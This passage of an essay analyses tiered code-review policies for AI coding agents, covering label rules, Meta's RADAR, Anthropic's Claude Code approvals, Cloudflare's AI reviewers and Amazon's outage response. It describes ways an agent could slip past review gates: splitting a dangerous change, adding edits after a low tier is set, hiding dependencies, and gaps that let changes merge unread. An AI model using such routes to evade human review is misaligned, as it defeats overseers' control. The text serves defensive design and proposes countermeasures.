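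The third remedy is to grade the behaviour that changes instead of the file. Correcting a comment in payments code shouldn't require the same review as adding a refund rule. Grabowski's contracts are one way to separate the two, but the program compares text and cannot reliably judge meaning. In the trial, an AI model shortened a specification from 55 lines to 50 while keeping every promised operation. The program still rated the change HARD because the model had reworded promises that another component relied on.

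That mistake only gives someone a few extra minutes of reading, but the opposite mistake could be dangerous. Suppose the contract for dates specifies "the whole number of days between two times". Rounding up and rounding down both satisfy it, so the agent's fix would get no gate even though it changes when customers owe late fees. A language model could compare the code's behavior before and after the change, but it would still need information about the late fees to assess the harm.

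Boundary tests are probably the best place to start, because they can prevent harm even when a change is assigned the wrong tier. Grading changes by behaviour is safest for narrow classes that a program can verify, such as comment-only edits. Distance seems more useful for deciding which top-tier changes to read first than for removing changes from that tier.

### Changes that get past the tiers

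Any version of this procedure will sometimes grade a dangerous change low, because an owner may not know about a loss or the graph may lack a link. Reviewers can look for these mistakes by reading a random sample of low-tier changes. If 15,000 changes a day are in the low tier, reading 1% of them takes 37.5 hours of work a day. If the procedure misgrades 1 in 1,000, the sample will include a misgraded change about once a week. If it misgrades only 1 in 100,000, that will happen about once every two years. Sampling can reveal a common mistake in the rules, but the company still needs staged releases and backups for the rare ones.

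A tier can also become wrong while a pull request is open. GitLab's design assesses each merge request once, then shows how many commits have been added since. That is reasonable while the level is only informative, but if a low level let changes skip review, an agent could get a low level and then add a dangerous edit. A company that acts on tiers should recalculate them after every new commit.

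Splitting a change can defeat any rule based on size. According to Buenahora, Tealium flags pull requests over 1,000 lines, and authors can clear the flag by splitting them. An agent that divides a 2,400-line change into three 800-line pull requests will avoid the flag, perhaps without intending to. Banning splitting would be a mistake, because small changes are easier to read. Osmani recommends telling agents to make small commits, and GitLab's *Code Review Flow* advises splitting very large merge requests because its AI reviewer may otherwise miss some context.

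The highest-label rule is harder to avoid by splitting a change, because each piece still takes the tier of the components it edits. But splitting can separate two steps that are dangerous only in combination. An agent might add an uncalled function that deletes inactive accounts, then later connect it to a nightly job. Grabowski's rules seem to have this weakness. Breaking a promise that nothing relies on is SOFT, and declaring a new dependency is AUTO, so an agent could do both without waiting for a person's approval. One defence is to group pull requests that belong to the same task and grade the combined change against the code as it was before the first one, similar to the FDA's comparison with the last cleared version of a device.

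Repeated errors, like the faulty retry rule copied into 400 services, are a different problem because each change may be graded correctly on its own. Suppose an agent replaces an outdated function in 300 low-tier components, in separate pull requests. If each change has an independent 1% chance of a fault, about three will be faulty. But if the agent has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the new function, there is a 1% chance that all 300 will be faulty.

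AI reviewers may not catch such a mistake. Osmani warns that models that check each other's work can miss the same problems, especially if they come from the same family. Using different review tools may help. Osmani cites an experiment in which four tools reviewed 146 pull requests and flagged 617 places in the code. Of those places, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. Some flags were presumably false alarms, but the tools clearly noticed different things.

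A campaign, meaning a group of changes that follow from one instruction, therefore needs its own tier as well as a tier for each change. The company could start with the highest tier of any change in the campaign and raise it by one if the changes affect many components. A person would then review the agent's instructions and the first few changes, and release the rest in batches. For the 300 changes, spending two hours on the instructions and 15 minutes on each of the first 20 changes would take seven hours, compared with 75 hours to review all 300 at the same rate.

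*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a more thorough version of this approach for a single change to 189 files in a 717,000-line codebase. A written specification was checked against the existing source code repeatedly until no more problems were found. The agent wrote the new code only after that, and the new code was then checked against the specification. This is a single case without a comparison, but it shows how reviewers could look for a shared misunderstanding before an agent copies it into many files.

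To apply a campaign tier, the review system has to identify which changes belong together. The simplest method is to record the original instruction in every pull request. If an agent divides its work among other agents, they should all record the original instruction.

### Who may change a label

Anyone, including a coding agent, should be able to raise a label, since a mistake would usually only add some review, but lowering a label should be harder. Grabowski's system similarly treats declaring a component protected as SOFT and removing the protection as HARD. An agent can ask for an exemption from a rule, but only a person can grant it, and it must have a named owner and an expiry date. If the exemption expires before someone renews it or fixes the problem, the system blocks further merges.

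In the online shop, lowering a component's label should require approval from the business owner who would deal with the loss and an engineer who knows the component. Neither approver should be waiting for the change that the lower label would speed up. The new label should also have its own pull request, so that an agent can't reclassify payments and edit its code in the same one. GitLab's design lets a person override a risk level, but requires a written reason and keeps a record of it. A company could use similar records to check whether one team regularly lowers its labels before a deadline.

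The tier of `dates` comes from `payments` and `checkout`, so its owner could not remove it from the top tier by changing its own label, which is already low. But someone could lower the tier by changing the graph, perhaps accidentally. If an agent replaced the import of `dates` in `invoices` with a lookup by name at run time, a static tool might miss the link between them. The review system should therefore calculate each change's tier from both the old and new graphs and use the higher result. Edits to the ownership file and the rules belong in the top tier.

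Owners may also label too many components as high, because people are more likely to blame them for an outage than for a slow review. The company can limit this by requiring owners to justify each high label by naming a specific loss from its list and explaining how the component could cause it. The company should also check the labels after each serious incident. When an owner leaves, someone else has to take over their labels.

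## How have tiered review policies worked in practice?

Meta, Anthropic and Cloudflare have published accounts of tiered review systems they use daily, and Amazon reportedly tightened the rules for its most important services after a series of outages in March 2026. Meta's account is the most detailed and has the most impressive safety figures, but those figures are weaker evidence than they first appear.

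### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) picks out diffs that can land without a person reading them first. According to Adams and colleagues, each diff must pass a series of checks that depend on who or what wrote it, and any diff that fails goes to ordinary human review.

| Source of the diff | What Meta checks about the source | Default Diff Risk Score threshold | Does a language model read each diff? |
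|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | People have approved the codemod | None | No |
| AI codemod | People have approved its configuration | Safest 20% (P20) | Yes |
| RACER runbook | Its record over the past 60 days | Safest 20%, or 50% (P50) for runbooks on an approved list | Yes |
| Engineer | Role, experience and on-call duties | Safest 5% (P5) | Yes |

A codemod is a program that makes one kind of edit in many files, such as replacing an outdated function. A deterministic codemod always makes the same edit in the same situation, so people can review the codemod once instead of reviewing each diff, much as the FDA can approve a class of changes in advance. An AI codemod's edits can vary, so RADAR examines each one.

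RACER is Meta's coding agent for routine maintenance, such as removing unused code or repairing broken tests. It follows runbooks, each containing prewritten instructions for one type of change. At the time of the study, it was landing about 3,000 diffs a week, and 59% of its changes landed without human revisions. A runbook qualifies for RADAR only if, over the past 60 days, it caused no production incidents, people rarely reverted or rejected its diffs, and it landed a minimum number of diffs. Meta permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas.

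Most engineers can use RADAR if they belong to an on-call rotation, although interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. If an engineer's diff passes the checks, it can land immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to determine whether the diff can skip that later review. The engineer can always ask for a human reviewer instead.

Engineers face a stricter threshold than bots. Adams and colleagues don't explain why, but a possible reason is that a runbook does one narrow job and has a track record at it, while an engineer's next diff could do almost anything.

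Sixty days without an incident is fairly weak evidence that a runbook is safe, because incidents are rare. Suppose an average diff has a 10 in 100,000 chance of causing an incident, and a runbook lands 1,000 diffs in 60 days. If its diffs are ten times as likely as average to cause an incident, the runbook still has a 37% chance of causing none. Reverts and rejections are much more common, so Meta can probably learn more about a runbook from them than from its incident count.

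Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 diffs, depending on its record, and approved diffs wait for a set period in which a person can still reject them. If an agent misunderstands its instructions, the cap limits how many copies of the mistake can land before someone notices. A cap of 2,000 could still let one mistake reach a large part of the company in a day.

The language model reads the code and classifies each edit as safe or risky. Safe edits include comments, formatting, logging, new tests and the removal of unused code. Risky edits include large structural changes and edits with security holes or apparent bugs. The model can approve a diff only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Adams and colleagues do not report how often it is right.

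### Where RADAR considers severity

RADAR accounts for severity mainly through exclusions set by hand. It does not approve diffs to open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, or code that requires additional reviews. It also checks engineers' diffs against lists of forbidden phrases, file names and paths. The Diff Risk Score and a runbook's record mostly measure likelihood.

The exclusions apply regardless of the score, so a person reviews a diff to the financial reporting code even if it scores among the safest 1%.

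The exclusions only cover code that someone has thought to list. In the online shop, the company might mark invoices as financial reporting code and leave `dates` unmarked. RADAR's published rules don't follow dependencies, so a change to how `dates` rounds would not trigger the exclusion for invoices. The language model might still stop the change, because it checks for changes to business logic that need human judgement, but it would have to detect that a rounding rule in a date library affects late fees.

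The thresholds also vary within Meta, because each organisation can choose its own. One organisation has effectively bypassed the score for bots' diffs and relies on the language model instead.

### What RADAR's results show

RADAR reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 (62%). At its peak, it reviewed about 25,000 a day. RADAR-reviewed diffs had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other diffs.

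RADAR selects the diffs least likely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show that it safely replaced human review. In the earlier study by Abreu and colleagues, 88.5% of serious incidents came from the half of diffs that the best risk model ranked riskiest. The safer half therefore had about one eighth the incident rate (11.5 ÷ 88.5), without any change in who reviewed the diffs. RADAR's exclusions and language model filter out more of the dangerous diffs, so selection could plausibly explain most of the difference. Because Meta did not assign diffs to RADAR at random, it would have to compare similar diffs with and without human review to separate the effect of selection from that of skipping review.

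If a group of ordinary diffs led to 300 reverts and 50 incidents, the same number of RADAR diffs would lead to 100 reverts and one incident. RADAR's diffs evidently still go wrong fairly often, but their faults are much less likely to cause an incident. This suggests that RADAR is better at finding diffs whose faults do little harm than at finding diffs without faults. Engineers may also be quicker to revert a bot's work as a precaution, which would explain some of the gap between the drop in reverts and the drop in incidents.

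Adams and colleagues give incident rates but not the number of incidents, which may be very small. If other diffs caused 10 incidents per 100,000, one fiftieth of that rate would be about one incident among all 535,290 RADAR diffs, and a second incident would double the rate. If other diffs instead caused incidents at the 0.17% rate in Abreu and colleagues' test data, one fiftieth of that rate would be about 18 incidents among the RADAR diffs.

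The rates are per reviewed diff, and RADAR landed only 62% of the diffs it reviewed. If the incident count includes only diffs that RADAR landed, the rate per landed diff would be about 1/31 of the rate for other diffs instead of 1/50.

Experts at Meta examined the incidents by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, although Adams and colleagues' wording is unclear. That would be encouraging, since faults usually look easier to catch in hindsight. But the experts could only examine faults that had become incidents. A reviewer might have caught others that Meta later fixed quietly or has not yet found.

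Meta also relaxed one of the score's thresholds from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. RADAR's approval rate after the change was 60.31%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that the change increased automation without making it less safe. But they don't give the earlier approval rate, and their revert and incident rates cover all RADAR-reviewed diffs together, so a rise in incidents after the change might not show up in them.

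The paper reports a reduction of over 330% in the median time to close a diff, which can't be literally true because no duration can fall by more than 100%. If human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer than RADAR's, the real reduction would be about 77%. If they took 3.3 times as long, it would be about 70%. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the median time diffs spend waiting for and undergoing review. Simple diffs would probably close sooner under any system, so RADAR may not account for the whole difference.

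Meta could learn more by giving a random 1% of the diffs that RADAR approves to engineers who don't know about the approval. This would show what kinds of fault people find in diffs that no human would otherwise have read. The workload would be fairly small: for the 331,720 landed diffs, it would have been about 3,300 reviews, or roughly 830 hours at 15 minutes each. Meta has already run a randomised trial of extra reviewers on risky diffs, so it has the means to do this.

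### How the Claude Code team decides who must approve

The Claude Code team at Anthropic has a more ambitious aim than Meta's. According to Wang's description of the process as of October 2026, the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, so that person may well be the engineer who asked for the change, and the change can merge without anyone else looking at it.

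Each change passes through several automated checks before the team decides whether it needs a person:

1. Claude runs the tests and the build, and another agent reviews the change without having seen the work that led to it.
2. After the pull request opens, several agents search it for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real.
3. A separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.
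4. A classifier, an AI model that judges how risky the change is, requires approval from no people, one or two.

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, describes a review process in which some parts of the code always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier decides. These include billing, the automatic updater and the files that control automated testing. An agent's approval cannot substitute for a person's.

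These choices are sensible, and together they cover all three parts of consequence. A billing fault can be severe because it takes customers' money. A fault in the updater may be hard to reverse, because a broken updater may be unable to deliver its own repair. The testing files have wide reach, since a mistake there could weaken the checks on every later change. The team may have had other reasons, but a list like this is a reasonable starting point for a company without a hazard analysis.

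The team measures how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long each change waits for review. It also tracks reverts and incidents. If either rises, the team takes this to mean that it has only moved human work from reviewing code to repairing it.

### What else changed at Anthropic

The share of the team's changes that were reverted fell by more than 40% between June and September 2026, while merged pull requests more than doubled. The classifier is only one possible cause of the drop. The other checks, the staged releases and a better coding model may also have helped. By 27 September, paddo was already writing about the new Claude Opus 5.5.

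Anthropic's approach to human approval changed over the same year. In March, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described a product whose agents comment on pull requests but leave approval to people. The share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54% after the company began using it. By October, the Claude Code team's classifier could let a change merge without human approval. Better comments should lower the revert rate and fewer human approvals should raise it, so the overall fall can't show whether removing human approval did any harm.

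The reverted share also leaves out faults that the team repairs with a new change rather than a revert, and agents make such repairs quicker to write. If engineers chose such repairs more often, the reverted share would fall even if just as many changes were faulty. To judge the classifier itself, a team would need to count the faults in each tier, including those fixed without a revert.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of AI review in one night, and an AI reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, according to paddo. The team also turns each past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model must score higher than the current version.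 This guards against the reviewer getting worse at catching past problems, but the tests cover only kinds of harm that the team has already experienced.

The main objection in paddo's post is that every reviewer is Claude, so they may all miss the same fault. To test this, paddo looked through five weeks of personal logs and found 51 reviews in which a model from another company had examined a change after Claude. In 45 of them, the other model found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real when asked to check, and in 29 it found a serious one. For example, two models separately noticed that a refund would count twice if the payment company was slow to respond. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

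The numbers are less dramatic than they look, because the 29 reviews covered only about 10 changes and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the reviews. Some bugs may also have entered the code between the two reviews, as paddo acknowledges. There was also no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Still, the examples are serious enough to justify testing the objection properly.

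### How a rule for human approval can fail

Anthropic now sells a tool that lets other companies write rules of this kind. *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for the tool's public test version, describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a codebase. For example, changes to billing code might need two approvers. Rules can also depend on the number of changed lines, who opened the pull request, or a classifier's output. If several rules match a change, the strictest one applies.

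The tool reads its policy from the main version of the code, not from the pull request, so an agent can't relax the rules and benefit from that in the same change.

The documentation is frank about how a change can still merge without an independent human reader:

- The company may not have told GitHub to require the check, in which case a pull request can merge without passing it.
- A rule that asks for one person may be satisfied by the author.
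- GitHub may count Claude's approval as the one approval that a separate rule requires.
- Claude may approve a change that no reviewer, human or AI, has examined, because permission to approve does not start a review.

A company whose policy requires "one approval" could believe that a colleague reads every change when only the author has seen some of them. Before relying on its tiers, the company should sample merged changes from each tier and check who read them.

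### Cloudflare's tiers depend mostly on size

Cloudflare sorts code changes into tiers, mostly by size, and the tier determines how many AI agents review the change. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) gives the rules and the results for the 30 days to 9 April 2026.

| Tier | Which changes it covers | AI agents | Reviews | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines in up to 20 files | 2 | 24,529 | $0.20 |
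| Lite | Up to 100 lines in up to 20 files | 4 | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger, or any change to a security-sensitive file | 7 or more | 78,611 | $1.68 |

A file counts as security-sensitive if its path suggests it is, such as a folder named "auth" or "crypto". This is the only part of the rule that accounts for severity, and it covers only security. An eight-line job that deletes old customer accounts would be in the trivial tier unless it were in such a folder, while a 150-line rewrite of the help pages would get the full review.

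As with the highest-label rule, the top tier was also the largest. It received 60% of the reviews, which limited how much money the tiers saved. If every review had cost as much as the average full review, the total would have been about $220,000 instead of $155,000, so the tiers saved at most 29%. The real saving was probably smaller, because short changes would be cheaper to review even with all seven agents.

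Sorting changes by size is easier to defend at Cloudflare than it would be at Meta or Anthropic, because Cloudflare does not present its AI agents as a replacement for human review. A dangerous change in the trivial tier gets a less thorough machine review, but people may still catch it. Another reason to sort by size is that larger changes give the agents more to read. The rule would be much riskier if Cloudflare used it to decide which changes people don't have to review.

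The agents can block a merge if they find a critical problem, but the system favours approval, and a single warning does not block an otherwise clean change. Engineers can override the agents by writing "break glass" in a comment, which they did 288 times, or on 0.6% of merge requests. Cloudflare is proud of this low rate, which may mean that the agents rarely block good changes, but the rate would also be low if they rarely blocked anything.

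Before the agents read a change, the system removes files that it classifies as noise. These include lock files, which record the exact versions of a program's outside libraries. Lock files can be thousands of lines long, and few people read them carefully, but a broken or malicious library update may change only a few of those lines. The system keeps database migrations, which alter the structure of stored data, even when a tool has labelled them as generated, because they can contain changes that need review.

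Cloudflare acknowledges that its agents are poor at judging effects on other systems. If a change to one service alters behavior that three others rely on, an agent can flag the change but cannot confirm that all three have been updated. The feature file behind the company's November 2025 outage would not have been assigned a tier, because it was not part of a merge request.

The published results cover costs, speed and the number of problems found. They do not include incidents or reverts, so they can't show whether tiered policies gave the most dangerous changes the most thorough reviews.

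### Amazon's outages and the rules that followed

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out, seeing prices or using their accounts. The causes of the incidents and Amazon's response to them are both in dispute.

The Financial Times saw a briefing for an internal Amazon meeting about the outages. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the newspaper's account, in which the briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked them to changes made with generative AI. The Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing and reported that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting. In an internal document obtained by CNBC, Dave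 Treadwell, the executive in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed incorrect advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the damage to its own systems, which "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". It also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

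Even the nature of the meeting is disputed. It is described as mandatory in the headline of Rogelberg's (2026) Fortune article, *‘Proceed with caution’*, but Amazon told the magazine that it was a routine weekly review.

The reports describe two different rules. The Decoder reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

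The other rule applied to services. Business Insider, citing internal documents, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 Tier-1 systems, which directly affect retail customers. According to NDTV's summary of the report, engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* adds that these systems include ordering and payments, and that the rules were meant to be temporary while Amazon built longer-term safeguards.

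Amazon's denial does not necessarily contradict the report of the reset, because a rule that covers every change to a payment system applies to engineers who use AI even though it isn't about AI.

The rule based on the service is also the more sensible of the two, if Amazon's explanation of the wiki incident is right. A rule about AI-written code would not have applied to that incident, because a person carried out the faulty action. The service-based rule would have applied if the action was a change to one of the 335 systems. Neither rule would have helped if the engineer typed a command directly into a running system, because reviewers never see such commands.

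Two reviews for every change to an important service can take a lot of time. If each of the 335 systems had 10 changes a day (an invented figure) and each review took 15 minutes, reviewers would spend 1,675 hours a day, or the full working time of about 210 people. A workload like that could be why a company would want such a rule to end after 90 days.

Given Amazon's own diagnosis that one person's mistake can affect far more of the site than it should, the company could instead limit what a single action can change, for example by applying it to one region at a time. Like a staged rollout, this would reduce the harm from bad advice, bad code and typing errors.

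If the reset began in mid-March, it should have ended around mid-June. Amazon does not appear to have reported whether outages became rarer or whether the extra reviews caught anything. The reset may well have helped, but at present it is only evidence of what a worried company chose to do.

### What each policy grades

The four companies don't all grade the same thing, so the same change could get very different treatment from each.

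| Policy | What it mainly grades | Where severity comes in | What a higher tier brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's RADAR | The author or automated source, then the change | Exclusions set by hand | A human reviewer |
| Claude Code team | The change | Protected parts of the code, and perhaps the classifier's judgement | One or two human approvals |
| Cloudflare | The size of the change | File paths that suggest security | More AI agents |
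| Amazon's reported reset | The service | The list of Tier-1 systems | Two reviews and written documentation |

Suppose an experienced engineer wrote the eight-line job that deletes old customer accounts. RADAR would probably send it to a person, because it adds new behaviour and the language model approves mainly routine edits. On the Claude Code team, the result would depend on the classifier, unless someone had already listed customer accounts among the protected paths. Cloudflare would assign two AI agents to review it. Amazon would require two reviews if the account system was in Tier 1, but it would also require two for a spelling correction there.

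Grading by service is the simplest of these methods and the most directly tied to harm, since someone has at least decided that customers would suffer if the service failed. But it barely distinguishes between changes to the same service. Grading by author is useful for automated sources with long records, but it doesn't measure how much damage a trusted author's mistake would do. A classifier can assess the content of each change, but it can take the company's obligations into account only if someone has supplied that information.

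The two-line rounding fix in `dates` would be a hard case for all of these policies. Cloudflare's would classify it as trivial because it is short. Amazon's would apply only if someone had counted the shared library as part of a Tier-1 system. RADAR would send the fix to a human reviewer if it came from an agent without an approved runbook, but wouldn't warn the reviewer that it could change when customers owe late fees.
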